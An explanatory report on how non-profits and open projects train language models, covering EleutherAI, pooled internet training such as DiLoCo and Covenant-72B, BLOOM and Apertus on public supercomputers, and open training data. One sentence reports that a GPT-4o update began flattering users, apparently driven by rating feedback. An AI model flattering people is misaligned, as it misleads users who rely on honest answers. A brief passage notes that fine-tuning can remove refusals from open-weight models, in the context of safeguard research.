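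The shortage also limited how well the group could train the model it chose. Developers normally try several settings, such as how far each step changes the parameters, and keep the best. Black and colleagues could not do this at full size, so they estimated the settings from small experiments and OpenAI's published values for other sizes. They wrote that their choices were almost certainly no longer optimal and might never have been. They also found a mistake in the model's code when it was too late to restart training, though small tests suggested it did no harm. Tests and experiments used the equivalent of another 920 hours on the cluster, a third of the total, compared with more than nine-tenths at OpenAI in 2024.

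The chips themselves would be much less of an obstacle now. At the efficiency assumed earlier, training GPT-NeoX would take about 39,000 H100-hours, which would cost roughly $100,000 at $2.50 an hour.

### From a chat server to an institute

EleutherAI nearly fell apart after releasing GPT-NeoX. Leahy and Black left to run Conjecture, an AI safety company. Gao and Ben Wang, who had led the work on GPT-J, joined OpenAI, and the start-up Stability AI hired most of the members who knew how to build image generators. As people left, the server became less active, which gave the others less reason to stay. Biderman concluded that the group was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free. Leahy complained that volunteers could not be made to do boring work.

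OpenAI had faced the same competition for staff and responded by offering shares. Biderman instead looked for grants and part-time funding for contributors, with support from Stability AI. In early 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute funded by donations and grants. In its announcement, it said its biggest obstacle had been that members were trying to do research on top of a forty-hour work week, and that more than twenty regular contributors were now doing research full-time.

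The institute also changed its aims. EleutherAI had trained large models because researchers had no other way to get one. By the end of 2022, other groups had released models as large as GPT-3, and GPT-NeoX was tied with two others as the sixth-largest model anyone could download. Another large model from EleutherAI would have added little, but few groups with the skills to train models were doing so to study how training works.

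Pythia, EleutherAI's first major project of this kind, is a family of models built for comparison with one another. The first versions, released in December 2022, ranged from 19 million to 13 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained them all on the same text in the same order, and published many checkpoints of each model along with the order of the data. Researchers can therefore see exactly which text a model had been trained on at any checkpoint.

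Researchers can use Pythia to study memorisation, for example. If a model can reproduce a passage from its training text, they can look up when the passage appeared in training, check whether the model could reproduce it soon afterwards, and see whether a smaller model trained on it at the same point could too. Comparing two unrelated models would not answer these questions, because they differ in data as well as size. EleutherAI's members also used Pythia to study how models pick up social biases and how the frequency of a fact in the training text affects whether a model can recall it.

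Two papers cited the Pythia models within a week of their release. EleutherAI had earlier offered GPT-NeoX's checkpoints to anyone who asked, but had received no serious requests. Pythia was useful because of how EleutherAI had designed the comparison, and even its largest model was smaller than GPT-NeoX.

As of November 2026, EleutherAI has 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. It maintains training software and openly licensed text collections such as the Common Pile, and runs a yearly programme in which newcomers do research with a mentor. People have downloaded its models more than 100 million times. Some of its staff work on safeguards for open-weight models. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads it can fine-tune it to remove the refusals, so EleutherAI is looking for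 protections that survive fine-tuning.

### Why training normally needs a data centre

EleutherAI depended on one donor at a time for a whole block of chips. Other projects have tried to combine chips from many owners and locations. Universities, small companies and homes have plenty of these chips, but ordinary training methods cannot use them together over the internet.

In the simplest form of parallel training, every machine holds a copy of the model and processes different text. After each step, the machines average their corrections to the parameters so that the copies stay identical. For a model of 8.6 billion parameters, one set of corrections takes up about 17 gigabytes at two bytes per correction. The usual method of averaging sends roughly twice that through every machine's connection. Links between machines in a data centre carry tens of gigabytes a second, but a home connection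 with an upload speed of 300 megabits a second would need about 15 minutes for each exchange. GPT-NeoX's training took 150,000 steps, and at that speed the exchanges alone would take more than four years.

Breakdowns are another problem because a single one can stall the whole training run. According to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) in *Agora*, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, even though it used 16,384 H100s in purpose-built clusters. Volunteers' computers can go offline every few minutes.

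### Taking many steps between exchanges

DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, gets round much of this by making exchanges rare. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains alone on its own share of the text for a fixed number of steps and ends up with slightly different parameters, θ_r.
3. It calculates the total change it has made, Δ_r = θ − θ_r, and sends this to the others.
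4. All the sites average the changes and update the shared model: θ_new = θ − α × average(Δ_r).

α sets how far the shared model moves toward the average of all the sites' models. If α is 1, the new model is that average. The more steps a site takes alone, the less data it has to send, but the copies drift further apart and their average becomes a worse model.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a 72-billion-parameter model using 30 steps per round and a variant called SparseLoCo, which also compresses the changes. At 32 bits per parameter, a full set of changes takes up 288 gigabytes. Each site would send 8,640 gigabytes over 30 steps if it sent a full set after every step, but 288 gigabytes if it sent one set per round.

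The software compresses each update by dividing the changes into blocks of 4,096 and sending only the 64 largest in each. Each change sent takes 2 bits for a rough value and 12 bits for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The whole update is then about 2 gigabytes, roughly 4,400 times less than in ordinary training. Each site adds the changes it did not send to the next round's, so small corrections are delayed instead of lost.

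Each round took 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5 per cent of the time. With 20 sites taking part, each had to receive about 37 gigabytes from the other 19 in those 70 seconds, which required a connection faster than 4 gigabits a second. Lidin and colleagues give a download limit of 500 megabits a second per "node", which fits the reported time only if the limit applies separately to each of a site's eight chips.

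### The largest pooled runs

Companies organised the four large runs below, though researchers from Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, worked on Covenant-72B. The compute figures use the same formula as before.

| Model | Organiser | Parameters | Tokens | Machines | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 14 sites with 112 H100s | 6.0 × 10^22 FLOP |
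| Consilience (2025) | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | approved participants only | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | up to 20 sites at a time, each with at least 8 B200s | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP |

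INTELLECT-1 used about as much compute as GPT-NeoX, and Covenant-72B used about one and a half times as much as GPT-3. The early models did poorly on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25 per cent. Lidin and colleagues measured 32.7 per cent for INTELLECT-1 and 24.2 per cent for a checkpoint from Consilience's first run. Llama 2 7B, a smaller model that Meta trained in a data centre, scored 41.7 per cent.

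Covenant-72B did much better. It scored 67.1 on MMLU, while the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 65.6 after training with almost twice as much compute. Llama 2 was slightly ahead on most of the other tests, including HellaSwag (84.3 against 80.6). Pooled training can evidently produce a competent large model, but the comparison does not rule out some loss of quality. Llama 2 was nearly three years old by then, and Covenant AI had newer, better-filtered text and added instructions, mathematics and code towards the end of training.

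Covenant AI let anyone join, so it needed a way to reject useless or dishonest contributions. Its software tested a sample of the updates by measuring the model's loss on a little text before and after applying each one. It also checked whether each sampled update improved the model more on the text assigned to the participant who sent it than on other text. An update copied from someone else would not, and the participant who sent it would lose points. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, about 17 in an average round. This was fewer than Covenant AI had planned for, and it had to extend the training schedule.

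Unlike EleutherAI's volunteers, the participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for computing. An ordinary enthusiast could not have joined, because each site had to hold the whole model and the running totals that training keeps for each parameter. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, this takes more than a terabyte of memory, while a good gaming card has a few tens of gigabytes.

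Pluralis Research avoided the memory limit by dividing the model into seven consecutive stages. Each contributor's machine ran only one stage and compressed its results about a hundredfold before sending them on over the internet. The software sent more work to faster machines and bypassed any that disconnected. Avraham and colleagues reported that machines joined 669 times and left 607 times over 40 days, yet the system still produced 63 per cent as many tokens per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s. The model's performance also came close to that of a comparison model trained in a data centre.

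Because no contributor holds the whole model, the company hopes that the people who helped train it can keep control of it and earn money from it. That would give people a reason to lend their machines, but the aim differs from EleutherAI's, which was to give the weights to everyone.

### How far this is from the frontier

Grok 4's training used about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B's. Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet has been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year, and a thousandfold gap would close in about five years. In practice it would take longer, because frontier runs have grown since Grok 4, which dates from 2025. Twentyfold growth is also much harder to achieve with a hundred thousand chips than with a hundred. Epoch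 AI concluded that pooled training is technically feasible at frontier scale but that its organisers are unlikely to gather enough compute this decade.

Better methods for training across distant machines will also help the large firms. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that such methods let cloud companies spread one run across several of their own data centres, as well as letting communities train over the internet. Researchers at Google are still developing DiLoCo, most recently in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a run across a dozen sites using 10 gigawatts, more than five times OpenAI's entire power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects companies to build larger single sites first.

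A large donation of computing in one place can still give a non-profit more compute than pooling. Marin, a project that began at Stanford University and is now part of the non-profit Open Athena, started training a mixture-of-experts model in August 2026. The model has 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them on each token. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donated the computing, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) put the hardware at 11 Nvidia systems of 72 chips each and the planned compute at 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more than five times Covenant-72B's total and nearly 50 times GPT-NeoX's, but less than 1 per cent of Grok 4's.

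According to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026), Marin's team had grown from one full-time employee to ten in a year. The team planned to pretrain the model on 18 trillion tokens over about three months, ending on 1 December, and published the code, data choices and results during the run. Unlike EleutherAI in 2021, it had the resources to train a series of smaller trial models first, with up to 27.7 billion parameters. These used only about 1 per cent of the compute planned for the full run and revealed an instability that the team corrected before starting it.

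## BLOOM and Apertus: non-profit models trained on public supercomputers

EleutherAI had to wait for companies to lend it chips. Non-profits can also apply for time on government supercomputers, which researchers can use for free. BigScience, an international research project, trained BLOOM, a model of about GPT-3's size, on a French public supercomputer and released it in July 2022. Swiss universities trained Apertus on a much larger public machine and released it in September 2025.

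### How BigScience organised the work

BigScience began when GENCI, the French agency that provides supercomputers for research, granted it time on a machine called Jean Zay. The company Hugging Face and a group of language researchers in France started the project, then opened it to others. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, and that hundreds of them contributed directly to the project's releases. They included linguists, lawyers and philosophers as well as programmers.

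The participants split into 30 working groups, each responsible for one part of the project, such as the training data, the model's design or its evaluation. Chairs ran the groups, and members could join several, which helped the groups share information. The organisers started with eight of the most widely spoken languages. Any three or more people fluent in another language could then add it if they agreed to pick the sources and guide the processing. Volunteers listed 252 sources, many of them at events held with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. Fluent speakers also set the rules for separating real prose from spam in each language.

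The resulting collection, ROOTS, held 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. About 30 per cent was English. The 22 African languages of the Niger-Congo family together made up about one part in 4,000, and Chitumbuka, spoken in Malawi and Zambia, had 170 kilobytes, roughly the length of a short novel. A model can learn very little of a language from that, so the number of languages in a model's training data is a poor guide to how many it can use.

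BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and trained on 366 billion tokens:

6 × (176 × 10^9) × (366 × 10^9) ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about a fifth more than GPT-3 and nearly seven times as much as GPT-NeoX. The final run used 384 A100 chips for about three and a half months and took 1,082,990 GPU-hours. One or two chips failed each week, but spare machines took over automatically and the software saved a checkpoint every three hours, so the failures caused little delay. At the prices and efficiency assumed earlier, the same run would now take about 270,000 H100-hours and cost about $670,000.

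In English, BLOOM performed roughly as well as the original GPT-3 and well below newer models such as OpenAI's InstructGPT. This was a good result for a model trained mostly on other languages and code. But GPT-3 was two years old by then, and Meta had released OPT, a model of the same size, to researchers two months before BLOOM.

BigScience then fine-tuned BLOOM on many tasks phrased as instructions, and the resulting model, BLOOMZ, did better. The benefit levelled off after 1 to 6 billion tokens, less than 2 per cent of what pretraining had used. In an earlier BigScience experiment, a model fine-tuned in this way had outperformed models ten times its size without such training. Post-training was already a way for a small project to improve its results with little extra compute.

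### What coordination cost

The project started in the spring of 2021, but the final run did not begin until March 2022, so the preparation took far longer than the training. This was partly because BigScience relied on volunteers, and partly because it first worked with older V100 chips, on which trial runs of a 104-billion-parameter model broke down and could not recover. It got A100s only later.

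Choosing sources by hand also limited the amount of text. ROOTS contained about 341 billion tokens, or two for each of BLOOM's parameters. While BLOOM was training, DeepMind published the 2022 study that produced the loss formula given earlier. It found that developers get the most from their compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. The best size for BLOOM's compute follows from putting D = 20N into the usual formula:

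C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

N = √(3.9 × 10^23 / 120) ≈ 57 billion parameters

A model of that size would have needed about 1.1 trillion tokens, more than three times what ROOTS contained. BigScience could extend the run by only 25 billion tokens, which meant repeating some of the text. GPT-3 was also trained on too little text for its size, so the original plan followed the best advice of its time. Even with earlier warning, the volunteers would have struggled to triple the collection, because they were checking it language by language.

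Some of the design choices were compromises too. BigScience ruled out a mixture-of-experts model because there was no widely used software for training one on GPUs at that scale. It also added a step to the model's calculations that made training more stable, although its tests showed that this step worsened the model's performance on unfamiliar tasks. Le Scao and colleagues later suspected that the number format on the V100s had caused the instability. The A100s supported a safer format, so the extra step may have been unnecessary.

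BigScience tested most of BLOOM's design choices on models of 1.3 billion parameters, but later research suggested that models larger than 6.7 billion parameters behave differently. A team with more chips could have run more large trials. BigScience's experiments still took a lot of its compute. The final training run accounted for only about 37 per cent of the project's estimated carbon emissions from computing, and trial runs, evaluation and other work made up the rest.

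The group had also hoped to create an international body through which the owners of text could control its use, but it ran out of time. It got explicit permission from some owners, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, but could republish only 223 of the collection's 498 parts. Researchers who want to study the full collection have to apply for access. BLOOM is therefore less open than Pythia, even though far more people took part in making it.

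### Apertus

ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal technology universities, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They relied on staff and students instead of inviting anyone to join. The technical report by Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), *Apertus*, lists a core team of 17 and about 70 other contributors. The models have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the larger one took about 16 times as much compute as BLOOM:

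| | BLOOM | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 176 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 366 billion | 15 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 2 | 214 |
| Training compute | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Chips | 384 A100s | up to 4,096 GH200s |
| GPU-hours | 1.08 million | about 6 million |
| Human languages in the training text | 46 | 1,811 |

Apertus was trained on far more tokens per parameter than DeepMind's rule suggests. That rule gives the best model for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper for everyone who runs it.

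Each GH200 combines a GPU of the H100's generation with an ordinary processor. At $2.50 an hour, 6 million GPU-hours would cost about $15 million. CSCS committed more than 10 million GPU-hours to Apertus and related models for particular fields, according to EPFL's *Apertus*, and the board that oversees the two universities also contributed funds. Apertus 70B used more than twice the compute that Marin planned for its 2026 model, but only about an eightieth of Grok 4's.

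The Swiss team set strict rules for its training data at a time when authors and publishers were suing other developers over theirs. Many websites have a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated collectors should leave alone. The team applied the January 2025 versions of these files to older copies of the web as well. If a newspaper began refusing AI collectors in 2024, for example, the team also removed articles that others had collected from it in 2015. The team filtered out personal information and toxic text, and excluded datasets whose licences were too restrictive.

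To stop the model from reciting its training text, the team also used a variant of ordinary training called the Goldfish objective, which leaves out a small share of the tokens when calculating the corrections to the parameters. The model never learns those tokens from that passage, so it has to guess them when reciting it and soon departs from the original. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this prevented word-for-word recall even of passages the model had seen 128 times, without harming its performance on other tasks.

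About 40 per cent of the pretraining text was in languages other than English, and post-training covered 149 languages, including Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's four national languages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that Apertus was the strongest fully open model of its size on multilingual tests and beat some open-weight models too. It did much worse on other tasks. Heise's *Apertus tested* noted that the team's own report already showed it could not compete with the leading models. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, put it about two years behind the best American models at launch, as Ibrahim (2026) reported in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

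### Why a smaller model scored higher

Apertus had more training compute than most non-profit models, but compute alone did not make it good at mathematics. The paper on Olmo 3, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, compares Apertus with Olmo on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. Apertus 70B Instruct scored 36.2 per cent and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 96.2 per cent. The Olmo model has less than half as many parameters and took roughly a quarter as many GPU-hours to train.

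Most of this 60-point difference reflects post-training. Apertus 70B Instruct starts writing its answer straight away, whereas Olmo 3.1 Think is a reasoning model, trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Through that training, it learned to write out a long solution, test it and correct mistakes before answering. The first version of Apertus had no such stage. It was fine-tuned on example answers and then taught which of several answers people would prefer. The scores therefore do not show that Olmo's pretraining was better, although the two models' pretraining data also differed.

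The Swiss team tested the effect of better post-training on its own models. For Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, it trained the original 8-billion-parameter model on another 4 trillion tokens and the 70-billion model on another 2 trillion, including images and audio. It then added reinforcement learning and an optional thinking mode. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that turning this mode on raises the smaller model's scores in mathematical reasoning by up to 20 points. The comparison uses the same model with the mode on and off, so neither size nor pretraining can explain the improvement. The gain is still much smaller than the gap on MATH, which suggests that the quality of the reasoning training matters as well as its presence.

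The new version also follows instructions better. Xu and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter model did so better than every model they compared it with, including open-weight ones, but they acknowledge that fully open models still trail open-weight models overall. Apertus also can't use outside tools in thinking mode, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's model description on Hugging Face, *Apertus v1.5 8B*. This is a handicap for tasks with several steps, such as finding and booking a flight.

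### Who uses Apertus

EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* quotes Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, as saying that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The developers want companies and public bodies to be able to inspect a model, adapt it and run it on their own machines. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate government documents without sending them to a commercial provider. The news site Bajour runs it in its newsroom to search years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions.

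By September 2026 people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times. Downloads are weak evidence of use, but the team also knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 adapted versions. AI Singapore chose Apertus as one basis for its Southeast Asian language models because it needed to know exactly what data the model had been trained on. Others found Apertus too weak. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tested it in a search tool for the city's residents. Liip found that version 1.5 gave more useful answers than the first version but still followed the sources less closely than commercial models did. Ibrahim reports that Liip had not used Apertus in any client project.

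Strict data rules may explain part of the weakness. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore said that a truly open model has to do without some data, which affects its abilities. The team also lacks the feedback that companies get from their users. According to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026), the team arranged in September 2026 to receive feedback on Apertus that people volunteer through Lumo, the AI assistant of Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email. The team plans to release Apertus 2.0 in 2027.

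### How researchers get time on public machines

A researcher who wants public compute usually writes a proposal explaining the project, how many GPU-hours it needs and why the software is ready to run. Reviewers choose among the proposals. A successful applicant receives a fixed number of hours to use within a set period, often a few months or a year, and may lose any unused hours when it ends.

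Public supercomputers are shared, so users submit each job to a queue, and scheduling software starts it when enough chips are free. Centres commonly limit how long one job can run, so developers have to save a checkpoint during a long training run, stop, and resubmit the job to the queue. A project as large as BLOOM or Apertus needs a special arrangement that reserves hundreds or thousands of chips for months, which makes other scientists wait longer. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads Apertus's user community, accepts that the project's share of Switzerland's public compute is a matter of debate.

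Sharing a supercomputer also causes problems with data. One collection of images and text for Apertus 1.5 took up about 700 terabytes, so the team had to compress and filter it early to stay within the centre's storage limits. To collect images for the model, the team also had to contact a huge number of websites, some of them on security blocklists. All of Alps, the Swiss supercomputer, reaches the internet through shared addresses. Repeated attempts to reach blocklisted sites could have led other networks to block those addresses, which would have cut off unrelated scientific projects too. A company with its own data centre would face only the storage problem, and in a milder form.

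### The size of public programmes

The American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. A federal task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. The pilot supported more than 700 projects in its first two years, according to TechNews' *美國國家科學基金會 NAIRR 計畫重塑科學研究成果豐碩，輝達贊助 AI 基礎設施居功厥偉* (2026). NSF has since begun to expand it, creating an operations centre in September 2026 to widen access to computing, according to Kelley's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026). The University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run the centre, according to Jamison's *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (2026).

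A month earlier, NSF had announced regional hubs that will share computing among researchers, students and teachers. The programme has $100 million and will start with ten hubs (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). If NSF spent all of it on renting H100s at $2.50 an hour, it could run about 4,600 for a year. OpenAI was using about 380 times as much computing power at the end of 2025. NSF also makes larger awards for particular projects, including one to the Allen Institute for AI.

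The European Union's AI factories combine publicly funded supercomputers with technical help for researchers and companies. By October 2025, the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, had chosen 19. Under its 2025 rules, companies could get up to 5,000 GPU-hours as beginners, or up to 50,000 as experienced users, through a quick application. Larger requests needed a fuller review. The European Commission has also proposed up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. A project with a whole gigafactory to itself could get the GPU-hours needed for Apertus 70B in less than three days.

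California's CalCompute is at an earlier stage. A September 2025 state law calls for a group to plan a public computing cluster and report by 1 January 2027, but only if the legislature funds the work. The US Department of Energy, which owns some of the world's largest supercomputers, is supporting open-weight models for science under a 2026 initiative. A laboratory that can download a suitable model needs compute only to adapt and run it.

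Most public allocations are far too small for pretraining a large model. In the NAIRR pilot, Nvidia's contribution gives a project at least four of its DGX machines for at least a month. Each machine has eight chips, so the minimum is about 23,000 GPU-hours, worth about $58,000 at $2.50 an hour. If the chips were H100s, that would be enough to train GPT-J twice, but BLOOM would take about 12 such allocations, after allowing for the H100's greater speed, and Apertus 70B about 260. The largest quick allocation under the EU's 2025 rules would cover less than 1 per cent of Apertus 70B's GPU-hours.

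For other research, 23,000 GPU-hours is enough to run five of the 7-billion-parameter data comparisons described earlier, or more than 270 of the 1-billion-parameter ones. Spreading compute over 700 projects therefore supports many experiments but no large model. BLOOM and Apertus exist because France and Switzerland each gave a single project an unusually large share of its public compute.

### Where the public money goes

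Critics of these programmes, including the AI Now Institute, object that much of the money goes to the companies whose power public compute is supposed to reduce. Both Jean Zay and Alps use Nvidia's chips, and some programmes rent machines from commercial cloud firms. Even donations can serve the donor's business, because researchers who spend a month on free Nvidia machines write software for Nvidia's chips, which makes them more likely to want the same chips next time.

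Supporters reply that anyone training a large model must buy or rent chips from somebody, and that the sums make little difference to the suppliers. NSF's $100 million for regional hubs is about 1/7,000 of what Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet expected to invest in 2026. Refusing to spend it would barely affect Nvidia's sales, but it would leave many researchers without chips. The public also benefits because companies that compete with the large firms can use Apertus, its code and its data for free.

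The objection is stronger for rented machines than for publicly owned ones. A cloud firm that rents out computing keeps the hardware, sets the price and can change its terms when the contract ends. France and Switzerland paid for their machines, so they could decide who used them and for what. But owners still need new chips every few years to keep up. BigScience moved from V100s to A100s, both made by Nvidia, during a single project.

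## Open training data, from Common Crawl to the Common Pile

France and Switzerland gave researchers access to chips, but the researchers still had to find training text. BigScience's volunteers collected too little for a model of BLOOM's size, and the Swiss team discarded some of its text because website owners objected to its use for training. Large firms start from the same public web pages and can add material that outsiders cannot get or afford.

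### What firms can add to the public web

Large technology firms get some of their training data from customers. A company that runs a chatbot can keep its users' questions, corrections and ratings, as far as its privacy terms allow. Google and Meta also hold years of videos and posts that outsiders can't easily copy in bulk.

Firms also buy data. In February 2024 Google agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit $60 million a year for its content, according to CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025). At the prices assumed earlier, $60 million would cover the computing for four training runs the size of Apertus 70B. The Next Web's *Reddit Q1 revenue jumps 69% to $663m, and shares rally 9%* (2026) reports that Reddit's "other revenue", which includes its data licences, reached $39 million in the first quarter of 2026. Meta will pay News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, up to $50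 million a year, according to Tobitt's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026).

Some of these payments are for uses other than training. Rob Kelly has logged 99 licensing deals and finds that they are becoming less likely to cover training, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Many firms now pay to use current articles in their chatbots' answers. Google, for example, has paid about 100 publishers based on how much their work contributes to its AI answers, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. Such deals improve a firm's products but don't necessarily give it more text for pretraining.

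Where the web has few good examples, firms pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write hard problems, model answers and marking schemes for post-training. In 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that organises such work, though Meta was also paying to hire Scale's chief executive.

Large firms can also survive lawsuits over their data. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for using pirated copies of their books. In 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had been wrong to take millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic settled that year for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. A second judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). According to the case's official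 website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the first payments were due to go out in late November and would cover about 70 per cent of each award.

The settlement cost about 100 times as much as the computing for Apertus 70B. Anthropic could pay it from a fast-growing business, while a similar claim would close almost any non-profit. Alsup's ruling also favours developers with money, because he accepted Anthropic's buying and scanning of printed books. But the ruling was one trial court's decision, and other cases continue. Tobitt counted around a dozen claims against OpenAI by June 2026.

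According to EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1*, lawsuits have hardly changed how companies gather training data but have sharply reduced how much companies disclose about it. Researchers at some companies told EleutherAI that lawsuits had stopped them from publishing work on training data. Small teams therefore have less to learn from than they did in 2020, when even closed laboratories described their data in some detail.

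### Does user data give a lasting advantage?

Search engines are the best-known case of a company gaining an advantage from its users' data. When someone types an unusual query and clicks on a result, the search company learns which page was useful, and the company with the most users sees the most unusual queries. In 2024 the American judge Amit Mehta found that Google's far larger volume of searches helped it stay ahead of its rivals.

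Developers of language models have more ways to replace user feedback. They can hire experts, write problems with checkable answers or train on a stronger model's outputs. Users' ratings can also mislead. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had begun to flatter people. OpenAI later concluded that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

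The firms with the most user data have not always built the best models, either. Meta has billions of users but was still trying to catch up in 2026, and xAI, which can train on posts from the social network X, had rented out its largest data centre. Anthropic became a leading developer with far fewer users than OpenAI. These firms also differ in staff, methods and compute, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of user data. It does show that user data is not enough on its own, and that a laboratory can build a leading model without having the most of it.

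Small projects can collect some conversations themselves. Researchers built WildChat, a public dataset of a million exchanges with ChatGPT. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) note in *Common Corpus* that more than 30 per cent of the requests were for creative writing such as stories, role-play and poems. A sample of this size is enough to show what people ask for, but it is tiny compared with what OpenAI has. If each of OpenAI's billion users held one conversation a week, they would produce a million in about ten minutes.

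### Common Crawl

Much of the text used to train both commercial and non-profit models comes from Common Crawl, an American non-profit founded in 2007 that copies public web pages and lets anyone download the copies. Its archive holds more than 300 billion pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the archive at probably more than 100 trillion tokens before cleaning, and gives the usual size of a training set as 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens.

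Common Crawl advertises 3–5 billion new pages a month, but its most recent crawl, which ran from 6 to 19 November 2026, collected 2.2 billion pages, including 768 million from addresses the crawler had never visited before (*November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). The crawler cannot collect pages that require a login, and younger men wrote a disproportionate share of the text it does collect.

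OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl data when it built GPT-3. Very small projects use Common Crawl too. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a Turkish model with 151 million parameters, about a thousandth of GPT-3's size. Its web text came from two 2026 Common Crawl releases and from collections that others had derived from earlier releases. If Common Crawl closed, the largest firms could keep using their own crawlers, but a team like ufakzeka-1's would have to rely on old copies or try to crawl the web itself.

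### How a crawl becomes training text

A raw crawl is poor training material. The pages in the November release average about 190 kilobytes each, most of which is layout code, menus and other clutter. Developers first extract the main text, typically only a few kilobytes per page. They then decide which pages to keep, which ones repeat each other and how much of each kind of text to train on.

EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile in June 2025 and published every setting they used to filter it. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) describes a series of filters. One drops text that it classifies as not English. Another scores web pages for quality. A third detects documents full of improbable words, a sign that a scanner has misread the page. Others remove abusive text and replace email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses with labels. Cleaning reduced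 the Common Pile's openly licensed web pages from 51 million to 6.9 million.

Duplicate documents waste compute and make a model more likely to reproduce its training text word for word. Kandpal and colleagues' software broke each document into every run of 20 consecutive words and treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90 per cent of these runs. This catches a news story that 50 websites have reprinted with different headlines, which a search for exact copies would miss.

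However, removing near-duplicates across a whole dataset can make the resulting models worse. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, note that this happened with another dataset, FineWeb-Edu, perhaps because good text is copied more often. They therefore removed repeats within each source but kept similar documents from different sources.

The last step, mixing, sets how often the model sees each source. A source's share of training is its size multiplied by the number of times it is repeated, divided by the total for all sources. In the Common Pile, the largest collection of research papers takes up 183 gigabytes, and the model reads it six times. US patents take up 661 gigabytes, but the model reads only a quarter of them:

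Papers: 183 × 6 / 3,997 ≈ 27 per cent

Patents: 661 × 0.25 / 3,997 ≈ 4 per cent

Kandpal and colleagues chose these weights by training a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens from each of the larger sources and comparing the results. By the usual formula, each test takes about 2.9 × 10^20 FLOP, or 200 H100-hours, and would cost roughly $500, which even a small team can afford.

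### The Pile and LAION-5B

EleutherAI released the original Pile at the end of 2020. It combined about 300 billion tokens from 22 sources and mixed code with prose, which was unusual at the time. GPT-Neo, which EleutherAI trained on it, was the first large language model whose makers had also published its training data. Other researchers then used the Pile to compare new model designs on the same text.

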